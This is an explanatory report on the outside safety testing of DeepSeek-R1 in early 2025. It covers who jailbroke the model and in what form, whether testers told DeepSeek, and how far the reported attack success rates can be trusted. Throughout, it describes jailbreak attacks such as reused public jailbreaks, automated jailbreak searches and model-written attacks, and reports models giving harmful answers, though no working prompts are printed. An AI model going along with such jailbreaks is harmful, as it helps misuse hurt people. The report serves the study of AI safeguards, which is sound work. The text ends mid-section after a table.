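# The safety testing of DeepSeek-R1 and whether anyone could have controlled what was published

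## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and why could anyone test it?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It was made by DeepSeek, an artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it for free. Within weeks, security companies, a rival laboratory, journalists and academics had tested it and published findings that its protections against misuse were weak. Some of these findings concerned biological weapons. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's products. The episode raised the question of whether any authority can decide what outsiders publish when they find that a capable model is unsafe. The answer depends a good deal on what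 DeepSeek had released, and in what form.

In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. In the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7%. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble reaching that model from mainland China. The release was still unusual. According to *DeepSh\*t*, an assessment for the security firm HiddenLayer by Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025), a lasting gap had until then separated the best downloadable models from the best models that companies kept on their own servers.

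The download contains the model's parameters, or weights, which are 671 billion numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. DeepSeek released the model under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence has no acceptable-use clause and does not require people who find a flaw to tell DeepSeek.

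R1 also shows its users the chain of reasoning, which OpenAI did not do with o1. DeepSeek had offered this since an earlier preview version, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Reasoning Revealed* noted. On release day the programmer Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, asked one of the smaller models for a joke about a pelican and a walrus and got about twenty paragraphs of reasoning before the joke. The reasoning gives safety testers extra evidence but complicates scoring, because a tester who sees harmful text in the reasoning and then a refusal has to decide which of the two counts. Martin and colleagues saw R1 discuss a politically censored topic in its reasoning and then decline to answer.

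### Safeguards, refusals and uplift

Safeguards are the training, filters and other measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are built into the weights late in training, when developers reward the model for declining such requests. Filters are separate programs that check a user's request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it, and they run on the server of whoever operates the model. A person who downloads the weights therefore gets the model's trained tendency to refuse but none of the developer's filters. That person can also weaken this tendency through further training, which changes the weights.

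A refusal is a response in which a model declines to answer a request. It doesn't show whether the model knows the correct answer, because a model can refuse a question it could answer correctly. A model can also answer confidently and be wrong.

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. With language models, much of this work is looking for jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. Researchers at the network-equipment company Cisco, who tested R1 soon after its release, defined the rate as the percentage of behaviours for which they found a jailbreak. Under that definition, one successful attempt is enough to count a behaviour, however many attempts failed first.

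Uplift, unlike the attack success rate, is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the means that person already has. It is the measure that matters most for weapons. To measure it directly, researchers would give one group of people the model and the internet, give a similar group the internet alone, and compare how far each group got with a task. A compliant answer that repeats a textbook raises the attack success rate but gives almost no uplift, and one with a serious mistake might set the reader back.

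Outsiders with a list of harmful requests and a small budget could estimate R1's attack success rate in days. Measuring uplift requires at least subject experts, and preferably human volunteers. Most of what the public learned about R1 in early 2025 came from tests of its attack success rate.

### The forms in which a tester could meet R1

People who wrote that they had tested "DeepSeek" or "R1" may have tested quite different things, and what they tested determined both what they measured and who could have stopped them.

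| Form | What the tester meets | Who can refuse access | Who can log use | Who can change the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, downloaded | R1 itself, without outside filters | Nobody, once copies are in circulation | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
| Distilled models, downloaded | A smaller Qwen or Llama model trained on R1's outputs | Nobody, once copies are in circulation | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
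| DeepSeek's app and API | R1 plus any filters that DeepSeek runs | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Copies on other companies' servers | R1 plus any filters that the host runs | The host | The host | The host, and sometimes its customer |

Willison put the full model's size at over 650 gigabytes and could not load it on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, so a tester needs to buy or rent a substantial server. The cost of that server is the only real barrier. Hugging Face, the website where DeepSeek posted the files, could take down a page, but the licence lets anyone who holds a copy post it again. Martin and colleagues reported that by 30 January a search there for "deepseek-r1" returned more than a thousand models, many of them modified versions. They wrote that the attractions of open weights include letting users keep their questions on their own machines and letting outside specialists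 red-team the model at length.

Distilled models are smaller models that developers train on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek published six, with 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Its download page listed the model each was built from. Four are versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two are versions of Llama, from the American company Meta. Nearly anyone could run one. Willison used an 8.5-gigabyte file on his laptop, and he pointed readers to a version of the smallest model that worked inside a web browser. He also noticed that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, confusingly offered the distilled models as different sizes of R1, so a user who asked for "deepseek-r1:14b" received a retrained Qwen. A result from a home computer in early 2025 is therefore almost certainly about a distilled model, and it is weak evidence about the 671-billion-parameter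 R1.

The licensing of these smaller models is also less clear. DeepSeek acknowledged that the two Llama versions derive from models under Meta's own licence, and Willison doubted that the MIT licence was compatible with it. It would have been up to Meta to pursue any conflict.

DeepSeek kept control over its app, its website and its API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests to the model). The app was slightly older than R1. In *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, the computer scientist Stoyanovich (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had launched it on 10 January and that it quickly reached the top of Apple's US App Store. Users of the website needed an account. In the API terms dated 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) reserved the right to restrict or close accounts without prior notice, to keep records of suspected illegal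 activity and to report it to the authorities. The company could also change or end the service. A tester who used the API was therefore measuring a system that might be different a month later, whereas the downloaded files do not change.

DeepSeek could also see what testers asked through its app or API, including questions about dangerous pathogens. According to the privacy policy that BGR quoted, the company might collect users' text, uploaded files and chat history, and it stored the information in China. *DeepSeek* (2025), a legal analysis by Ropes & Gray, found that the policy gave the company broad rights over this material, including the right to use it to train and improve its technology. An older version of the policy, from DeepSeek (2024), provided for scanning users' content for breaches of the rules. Testers who ran a private copy of the model did not send their questions to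 DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's terms have since become more explicit, and by March 2026 they forbade users of its services to probe its software or network for vulnerabilities without permission (DeepSeek, 2026). It is unclear whether this covers typing a list of harmful questions into a chat window. The MIT licence on the weights has no such condition, so a tester banned from DeepSeek's services could still download the model.

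Other companies soon ran R1 on their own servers. Microsoft was offering it to customers by 30 January (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*). Microsoft said it had red-teamed the model itself, and it provided a content filter that was on by default but that customers could turn off. A test on Microsoft's service with the filter on measures the combined effect of Microsoft's and DeepSeek's precautions. When DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025, Microsoft (2025) suggested that customers use the filter and carry out independent evaluations.

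### What DeepSeek published about safety

The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, has very little on the subject. The clearest passage concerns training. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model that it had already built, and trained it in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples of long reasoning, to give the model a readable style.
2. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on mathematics, code and logic, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
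3. A second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest general tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Further reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, with rewards for helpfulness and for "harmlessness".

The last stage of training added safeguards. Guo and colleagues judged helpfulness on the final summary alone but harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning, which is sensible for a model that shows its reasoning to everyone. They did not report which harms the reward covered or how well it worked.

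On a Chinese test of short factual questions, R1 got 63.7% right, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. Guo and colleagues blamed R1's tendency to refuse certain questions, which they did not name, after what they called safety reinforcement learning. Without that training, they wrote, it could have scored over 70%. Political censorship might explain the refusals, since Martin and colleagues found that R1 would not discuss Tiananmen Square when they asked in English. But it did give the square's location when they asked in Chinese, the language of the test, which weakens that explanation.

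DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse some requests and had noticed that this made it less accurate, but it published no measurement of the safety benefit. The paper reports more than twenty benchmarks on knowledge, reading, instruction-following, code and mathematics, but none tests how R1 responds to harmful requests or what it knows about weapons. Its plans for future work cover tool use, language mixing, sensitivity to prompt wording, and software engineering. DeepSeek published its own safety results only later.

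DeepSeek's other downloads had even less protection than R1. R1-Zero, an experimental model, was trained only with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, so it had no harmlessness stage. The distilled models were fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. According to the paper, their 800,000 training examples came from the third stage, before the harmlessness reward was introduced. Some of those examples may have contained refusals carried over from V3, and the largest distilled model may have kept some of the safeguards Meta had built into the Llama model it was based on. Still, there was good reason in January 2025 to expect the distilled models to respond differently from R1 to dangerous requests, and nobody had published safety figures for either.

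### Government testing in January 2025

The US and Britain already had government institutes that tested AI models for safety. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. (The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in mid-2025.) Britain's AI Safety Institute also tested models by arrangement with their developers. In late 2024 the two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the model DeepSeek compared R1 with.

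These arrangements were voluntary, and neither institute had announced one with DeepSeek. An agreement would have let government testers examine R1 before the public could, and report problems to the company privately while it could still delay the release. Once the weights were public, the institutes could download and test R1 without an agreement, just as a student or a security firm could. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later that year.

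## Who tested DeepSeek-R1 in the first weeks, and whom did they tell?

Private testers were much quicker than governments. A security company published jailbreak results for R1 seven days after its release, and five more groups had published theirs by the end of that week. None of the six wrote that it had warned DeepSeek before publishing.

### From January to April 2025

The earliest of these publications was *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), a blog post of 27 January by KELA, an Israeli company that monitors cybercrime. KELA's red team used DeepSeek's own chat service, including its web search and visible reasoning, and obtained malicious code and instructions for making weapons. For some examples, the team reused jailbreaks that had circulated since early 2023. KELA quoted a leaderboard ranking from 26 January, so it was still working on the post the day before publication.

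Technology shares also fell sharply that Monday because of DeepSeek. By Wednesday, Fortune (2025) was reporting KELA's findings alongside the discovery of an unprotected DeepSeek database, which the cloud-security company Wiz had announced that day.

Five researchers at two Spanish universities, Mondragon and Seville, came to R1 while testing o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that the public could not yet use. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) explained in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* that they belonged to OpenAI's early-access programme, which lets selected outsiders test models before release. They began testing o3-mini on 21 January. On 28 January they began putting the same 1,260 requests to R1's 70-billion-parameter distilled version, since the full model would not run on their hardware. Their paper appeared on 30 January. They called its data preliminary and said they had given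 priority to timely results, with a more rigorous version to follow.

Two American security companies published on the same day. At HiddenLayer, Martin and colleagues tested R1 by hand and with their own automated tools. They advised companies not to use R1 in any live product, even on their own servers, until security specialists had examined it further. Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the large network-security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. Its researchers tried three jailbreak techniques on one of the largest distilled models. They amended the post twice the next morning, once to clarify the text.

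On Friday 31 January, Enkrypt AI (2025), a Boston company that sells AI safety tools, announced its results in a press release. The release opened with the trillion dollars that DeepSeek had reportedly wiped off stock markets. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, dated the test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania to the same Friday. Cisco said that test cost less than 50 dollars in total.

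The next finding came from Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the company's tests in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), a podcast interview released on 5 February. He told Schneider that Anthropic had run national-security evaluations on "the DeepSeek models", covering information about biological weapons, and that DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested. He gave no figures and did not say which version Anthropic had tested or when.

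Around 8 February, the Wall Street Journal reported its journalists' own test of DeepSeek's chatbot, along with results they had gathered from outside specialists. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted the story two days later as *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (Schechner, 2025). Academic groups published further safety papers on R1 in March and April.

| Date (2025) | Tester | Country | Which R1 | Form of publication |
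|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | KELA | Israel | DeepSeek's own chat service | Company blog |
| 30 January | Mondragon and Seville universities | Spain | 70-billion-parameter distilled model, downloaded | Academic paper, with data |
| 30 January | HiddenLayer | United States | R1, plus a structural analysis of a distilled Qwen model | Company blog |
| 30 January | Unit 42 | United States | One of the largest distilled models | Company blog |
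| 31 January | Enkrypt AI | United States | "DeepSeek-R1", size not given | Press release and report |
| 31 January | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | United States | "DeepSeek R1", size not given | Company blog |
| 5 February | Anthropic | United States | "The DeepSeek models", version not given | Podcast interview |
| About 8 February | Wall Street Journal | United States | DeepSeek's chatbot | Newspaper article |
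| March and April | University groups | Several | Varied | Academic papers |

Two of the eight tests up to early February were certainly of DeepSeek's own chat service, and two were of distilled models. The press rarely distinguished between them. Computer Weekly, for instance, reported that Unit 42's techniques worked against "DeepSeek models". Unit 42 had used that phrase itself, but its examples came from a single distilled model.

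### Contacts among the testers

These publications show no sign of a joint plan, shared test questions or an agreed release date. The Spanish team used requests its own software had written in November 2024. Cisco drew 50 at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours. Unit 42 tried out its techniques on a handful of tasks, mostly related to hacking.

Some testers also seem not to have known about the others. Cisco said on 31 January that it had tested R1 because "there hasn't been much discussion about this model's security". KELA had published its post four days earlier, Fortune had covered it, and HiddenLayer and Unit 42 had published the day before. Arrieta and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic safety assessment of R1 and o3-mini. Testers working to a common schedule would be unlikely to make either statement.

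There were some contacts among the testers, though none of them amounts to a campaign. The Cisco test was a collaboration between the university and a team from Robust Intelligence, a company that Cisco had bought. Martin and colleagues mentioned Wiz's database discovery in their own post a day later. Unit 42 wrote that Palo Alto Networks had shared its findings with fellow members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies that exchange information about attacks, and that members use this information to update their customers' protection. The company was passing on results it already had, probably as a matter of routine, because its December jailbreak study closed with a similar notice.

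The Wall Street Journal did more than anyone else to bring the testers' work together in one article. Tech Monitor's summary of the article listed Unit 42, KELA and a third security company, CalypsoAI, as the specialists who had tested R1. KELA and Unit 42 had already published their findings. The newspaper also put similar requests to ChatGPT and other Western models for comparison, and they refused.

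It is fair to call the testers uncoordinated. They published in the same week without needing to agree on a date, because they were reacting to the same news. Without a plan, several groups ran much the same tests on different versions of the model, and nobody could decide for all of them which details were too dangerous to publish. However, their shared finding is harder to dismiss because groups with different questions and different versions all found weak safeguards. Their work was not fully independent, since KELA and HiddenLayer both relied partly on the same kind of old, public jailbreaks.

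### Contacts with DeepSeek

In computer security, "coordinated" also has a narrower meaning. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker and allows time for a repair before publishing. Most of the R1 tests look uncoordinated by that standard too. KELA, Cisco, Enkrypt AI, HiddenLayer, Unit 42 and the Spanish team all described their tests, but none described sending the results to DeepSeek before publication. Some may have done so without mentioning it.

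Wallarm, another security company, may have been an exception. Its researchers jailbroke DeepSeek's model at about the same time, and a reworded repost of a press story about them is titled *Wallarm Informed DeepSeek about its Jailbreak*. The repost is poor evidence, but it is enough to make it unsafe to say that no jailbreak tester ever told the company.

DeepSeek contributed almost nothing to the exchange. When Dyos asked for a comment on the Cisco results, the company did not immediately respond. The public replies to Amodei came from other people in China. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated several posts from the social network WeChat. One writer agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people who used it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Another called Amodei a long-time rival of China's AI industry and accused him of double standards.

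Amodei at least addressed DeepSeek directly, though only in public. When Schneider asked whether he had a message for the company, he replied that its engineers seemed talented and should take concerns about misuse and autonomous AI seriously, but that he most hoped they would come to work in the United States. Earlier in the interview he had said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He did not say that Anthropic had sent its test results to DeepSeek.

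The testers could also have gone to the Chinese authorities. According to Tech Monitor, DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024, promising to test their models. Evidence that R1's safeguards were weak was directly relevant to that promise. None of the testers reported sending the ministry anything.

Telling DeepSeek privately could have done little about the downloaded models, which the company had no way to recall. But KELA and the Wall Street Journal tested DeepSeek's own chat service, where the company could have added filters overnight, so they can't argue that DeepSeek was unable to act. KELA itself noted that one of the jailbreaks it used no longer worked in its original form on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI had fixed the problem.

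KELA's best defence is that its main examples used methods that had been available online for two years, so a few weeks of silence would not have kept them from anyone who wanted to misuse the chatbot. That defence is weaker for a newly invented jailbreak, and it does not justify publishing the chatbot's harmful answers.

### The database that Wiz found

Wiz examined DeepSeek's computers from the outside rather than testing the model. Its researchers mapped about 30 of the company's internet addresses and, according to Wiz, found a database within minutes that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' conversations in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and might then have reached other parts of the network.

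Wiz listed the database's tables to confirm what it had found and ran no queries more intrusive than that. Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* (2025) describes how the researchers, unsure how to report a flaw to a young company in China, wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Someone locked the database within 30 minutes. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* adds that Wiz never received a reply and that DeepSeek reportedly had no public-relations staff. Wiz announced the discovery on 29 January, after the database was locked.

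CyberScoop reported that Wiz had found the database earlier in January and that DeepSeek closed it within hours. Engadget reported no evidence that anyone else had come across the data, whereas Silicon UK reported that Wiz thought it likely others had. In every account, Wiz told DeepSeek, DeepSeek fixed the fault, and then Wiz published.

Only DeepSeek could add the missing password to its server, and once it had, every user was protected and intruders could not use what Wiz had published. No one can fix a weak safeguard in a downloadable model for every user at once. The legal position was probably different too, because Wiz had connected to someone else's server, while most people who downloaded R1 ran it on their own machines.

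The episode also shows that outsiders could reach DeepSeek even though it had no press office. A researcher who sent enough emails got a result within the hour in the last week of January, when the company was at the centre of world news. DeepSeek might not have dealt as quickly with a report about jailbreaks, which are much harder to fix.

### Six unnamed models and one named one

Unit 42 had treated other companies more gently a month earlier. Its study *Bad Likert Judge*, published on 30 December 2024 according to Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots*, tested a new jailbreak technique on six leading language models and called them Model 1 to Model 6. The researchers explained that they could not evaluate every model on the market and did not want to "create any false impressions about specific providers".

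Model 6 complied with 59.4% of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak, which the researchers attributed to its relatively weak safeguards. Its provider benefited from the anonymity, because customers paying for the model had no way of learning that it was Model 6.

In January, Unit 42 put DeepSeek in the title. It didn't explain the change, and its earlier reason for withholding names applied at least as strongly. The researchers had again left most of the market untested. Their examples also came from a distilled model rather than R1 itself, so naming DeepSeek invited the kind of false impression they had been careful to avoid. They wrote that they had no reason to believe DeepSeek's web-hosted versions would respond differently, but R1 had gone through the harmlessness stage of training and the distilled models had not, which was some reason to expect a difference.

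There is a reasonable case for naming DeepSeek. The December study was about a technique, so it did not matter whose models the researchers used. The January post gave advice about a product that employees were starting to use at work, and readers could not act on it without knowing the product's name. But Unit 42 did not follow this principle elsewhere. It also withheld the names in a separate study of commercial AI web products, again to avoid creating false impressions about providers, and it gave the same explanation in a further study of a jailbreak technique.

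Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, later told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek was "more vulnerable to jailbreaking" than other models (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025). He may well have been right, but Unit 42 had published no figures for DeepSeek to compare with those for the six anonymous models, so readers could not check his claim against its data.

Journalists had meanwhile removed some of the anonymity by testing named chatbots themselves. By 6 January, two weeks before R1 came out, Techopedia had found that the December technique worked on chatbots from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The journalists considered the answers fairly general and not very alarming, and did not single out DeepSeek as the worst.

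### What the testers stood to gain

Most of the January testers sold a remedy for the problem they reported. KELA illustrated its post with screenshots from AiFort, its product for testing AI systems, and ended by offering a free trial. Martin and colleagues closed by recommending three HiddenLayer products. Unit 42 directed readers to Palo Alto Networks' security software and to a paid assessment. Cisco mentioned that its test method resembled the one in AI Defense, a product it sells, and later advised businesses to add protective filters from a third party. Enkrypt AI's chief executive called guardrails and continuous monitoring essential, and his company supplies both. Wiz put an invitation to book a demonstration below its account of the database.

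In the comments under Cisco's post, one reader accused the company of pandering to big players and undermining a newcomer. Others pointed out that two American models in the same chart had not done much better than R1.

Anthropic's interest was different. Amodei told Schneider that his company's main competitors were those who released strong models, whether or not they published the weights, and that DeepSeek was now possibly one of the few companies able to train at the frontier. He spent much of the interview arguing for tighter US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold DeepSeek back. He also mentioned that Anthropic had released a defence against jailbreaks that day. But he volunteered that he did not think current models were dangerous in the way his test was designed to detect, which makes it less likely that he was simply trying to frighten people away from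 a rival.

The Spanish researchers had the least to gain commercially. Public bodies funded them, their testing software is free, and they published the requests and the models' answers so that others could check their scoring. But OpenAI gave them access to o3-mini, which did far better in their tests than DeepSeek's model. They disclosed this access in a footnote on the first page. Academics also benefit from publishing early on a widely discussed subject.

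A commercial motive does not make a result false, and a sceptic could download the model and repeat much of the work. The motive probably had more influence on which results the public saw. A company that sells protection has little reason to publish a test in which a famous new model behaved well, so the absence of reassuring reports in January is weak evidence about R1. The speed and tone of the alarming reports partly reflect a week in which any headline mentioning DeepSeek would attract readers.

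### Testing by the companies that offered R1

Companies that ran R1 for their own customers had a different reason to test it, because its misbehavior could damage their reputations. Microsoft is the clearest example. It told customers that it had red-teamed R1, and it must have done so in the ten days or so between the model's release and its arrival in Microsoft's cloud catalogue, about as quickly as the security companies. Microsoft's announcement contained no scores, so customers could not compare the company's results with Cisco's or tell which harms the testers had covered.

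Martin and colleagues mentioned that Microsoft also planned to put a distilled Qwen version of R1 on its Copilot+ PCs. Red-teaming R1 for the cloud catalogue could not show whether that smaller model was safe.

Customers may have read more into such offers than the companies had promised. One commenter under Cisco's post noted that Nvidia and Amazon's cloud service were already distributing R1, assumed they must have been satisfied about the threats, and asked, "Am i missing something?" A company can reasonably offer a model with weak safeguards if it supplies filters and tells customers to use them, so hosting R1 did not contradict Cisco's finding.

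Companies in China were adding DeepSeek's models to their products at the same time. Tech Monitor, drawing on Reuters, reported that Tencent and Huawei had built the models into their services, that the three large state telephone companies were working with DeepSeek, and that the carmaker Great Wall Motor had added DeepSeek's model to a system for connected vehicles. The report mentioned no safety tests by any of these companies.

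## What did the jailbreak tests measure, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

The testers of early 2025 agreed that R1's safeguards were weak, but their headline figures ran from 12% to 100%. That range could arise without anyone making a mistake, because the testers used different requests, model versions, attack strengths and ways of counting answers. Each of these choices can move a result by tens of percentage points, and some helped R1's rivals more than R1.

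### Cisco's 50 requests

The 100% figure came from researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, who ran an automatic jailbreaking program against R1 and several rivals, using 50 random requests from HarmBench. They set each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so that repeating the test should give similar answers. Software identified the refusals, and people checked the successes. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* listed five rivals, two from OpenAI and one each from Meta, Google and Anthropic.

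Cisco's chart gave percentages. Because the test used only 50 requests, these are easy to convert to counts, which show how much chance could have affected each result.

| Model | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
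| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell between Claude and Llama, going by the range that SecurityWeek reported.

The last column is the exact 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count. If the program could jailbreak R1 on a share *p* of all the requests in HarmBench, the chance of 50 successes out of 50 would be *p*⁵⁰. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when *p* is about 0.93. A model that resisted one HarmBench request in 15 could therefore still have scored 100% in Cisco's test.

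The difference between R1 and Llama is too small to be meaningful. In 100 trials across the two models, only two attacks failed, both against Llama. If the models were equally vulnerable, the chance that both failures would be Llama's is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.25. Doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives a *p*-value of about 0.5 under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of counts, so chance would produce a gap this large about half the time. GPT-4o resisted seven requests and R1 none, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.012 on the same test. That is good evidence of a real difference, although it narrowly misses a stricter threshold that accounts for comparing R1 with five other models. The gaps between R1 and the Claude and o1 models are far too large to be due to chance.

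Fisher's test treats the requests sent to each of the two models as separate samples, but Cisco seems to have sent the same 50 to every model, so a paired test fits better. Because R1 never resisted, the totals are enough to calculate it. The *p*-values barely change, at 0.5 against Llama and 0.016 against GPT-4o.

Cisco's data support the claim that R1 was easier to jailbreak than the best-protected American models, but they don't show that it was worse than Llama, the other open-weight model in the chart.

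Cisco also counted a behaviour towards the 100% after one successful jailbreak, and it did not say how many attempts the program could make. Its statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" describes the final result of each search for a working jailbreak. Later tests found that R1 refused many harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

Outsiders could not check much of this. Cisco's post did not even say how many parameters the tested model had, and a reader asked about it in the comments. Another asked for a few harmless examples of the 50 requests, and a third asked for the detailed procedure. Keeping the successful attacks private was sensible, but Cisco could have published the number of attempts and the size of the model without helping anyone misuse R1.

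### OpenAI's filter in the Spanish test

Arrieta and colleagues used far more requests than Cisco, so chance is not the main worry in their results. Their software wrote three requests for every combination of six writing styles, five kinds of persuasion and 14 topics, for a total of 1,260. They wanted these to resemble what ordinary users might type, so the test puts much less pressure on a model than Cisco's program did.

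The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and unknown, then read every answer marked unsafe or unknown. For the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1, GPT-3.5 marked 161 answers unsafe and three unknown, and the researchers confirmed 151 of these as unsafe. For o3-mini, it marked 20 unsafe and four unknown, and they confirmed 15. The confirmed unsafe rates were 12.0% for the DeepSeek model and 1.2% for OpenAI's, the tenfold difference they reported in their summary.

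But the two models were not tested under the same conditions. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests with a policy message, apparently before o3-mini had received them, and Arrieta and colleagues counted each rejection as a safe answer. They could not switch the filter off or download o3-mini, and they acknowledged that they were therefore assessing OpenAI's whole system. The distilled model ran on their own server with no filter.

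Leaving out the blocked requests, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe answers to the 695 requests that reached it, or 2.2%. This is closer to a measurement of the model itself, but it is still not a fair match for the DeepSeek model's 12.0%, because the filter had probably removed the most obviously harmful requests. To match the DeepSeek model, o3-mini would have had to give another 136 unsafe answers to the 565 blocked requests. That rate of 24%, eleven times its rate on the requests it did receive, seems unlikely. So o3-mini was probably safer than the DeepSeek model even without its filter, but these figures don't show by how much.

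An earlier study by the same researchers offers a better comparison. It put the same 1,260 requests to older OpenAI models before, they wrote, OpenAI's service had this filter. GPT-3.5 marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, before any human check. The matching figure for the DeepSeek model is 161, about twice GPT-4o's rather than ten times. The researchers thought GPT-3.5 itself might have done worse than the DeepSeek model.

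The DeepSeek model in this test also differed from R1, because it was a retrained Llama that had not gone through the harmlessness stage of R1's training. Unit 42 had used a distilled model too. The Spanish result is good evidence about a model that many people were running at home, but at best indirect evidence about the 671-billion-parameter R1.

Whether it is fair to compare a filtered product with a bare model depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing between OpenAI's service and a free download would want the filter included, because the service comes with it. Someone who wants to know how DeepSeek's training affected its model has to compare it with other unfiltered models, or put the same filter on all of them.

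### Enkrypt AI's ratios

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) compared R1 with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3 Opus, and presented the results mainly as multiples. Each headline multiple compares R1 with only one of these models, and not always the same one. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* gave R1's own rates. Dividing each rate by its multiple gives the other model's approximate rate.

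| Type of test | R1's rate | Headline multiple | Implied rate for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 11 times o1 | about 4% |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | 4 times o1 | about 20% |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 4 times GPT-4o | about 1.7% |
| Biased output | 83% | 3 times Claude 3 Opus | about 28% |

The choice of rival matters most for bias. On the same page, Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, two of the three rivals. A reader who saw only the headline would think that R1 was unusually biased, when Claude was the exception.

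A multiple also looks more precise than it is when the rival model's rate is low. Neither Enkrypt's summary nor Computer Weekly gave the number of prompts. If the harmful-content test had used 100 prompts, o1 would have failed about four, and the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 1% to 10%. R1's 45% would then be anywhere from 4.5 to 40 times as high. The difference between 45% and 4% would still be large and real, but the true multiple could be far from 11. Enkrypt's separate multiple for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content has other problems.

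In the toxicity test, more than 93% of R1's responses contained no profanity, hate speech or extremist material. Describing the result as "four times more toxic than GPT-4o" makes it sound alarming.

### Plain requests and attacks

Two academic papers that spring tested R1 with and without jailbreaks, and also tested V3, the general model DeepSeek built from the same base. They give a much better idea of what R1's safeguards did.

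In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an April study of R1's reasoning, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) used 200 requests from six HarmBench categories. They first gave each model the plain requests, then tried again with jailbreaks they had R1 write. To judge the answers, they used Llama-Guard, a version of Llama that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers under attack |
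|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |

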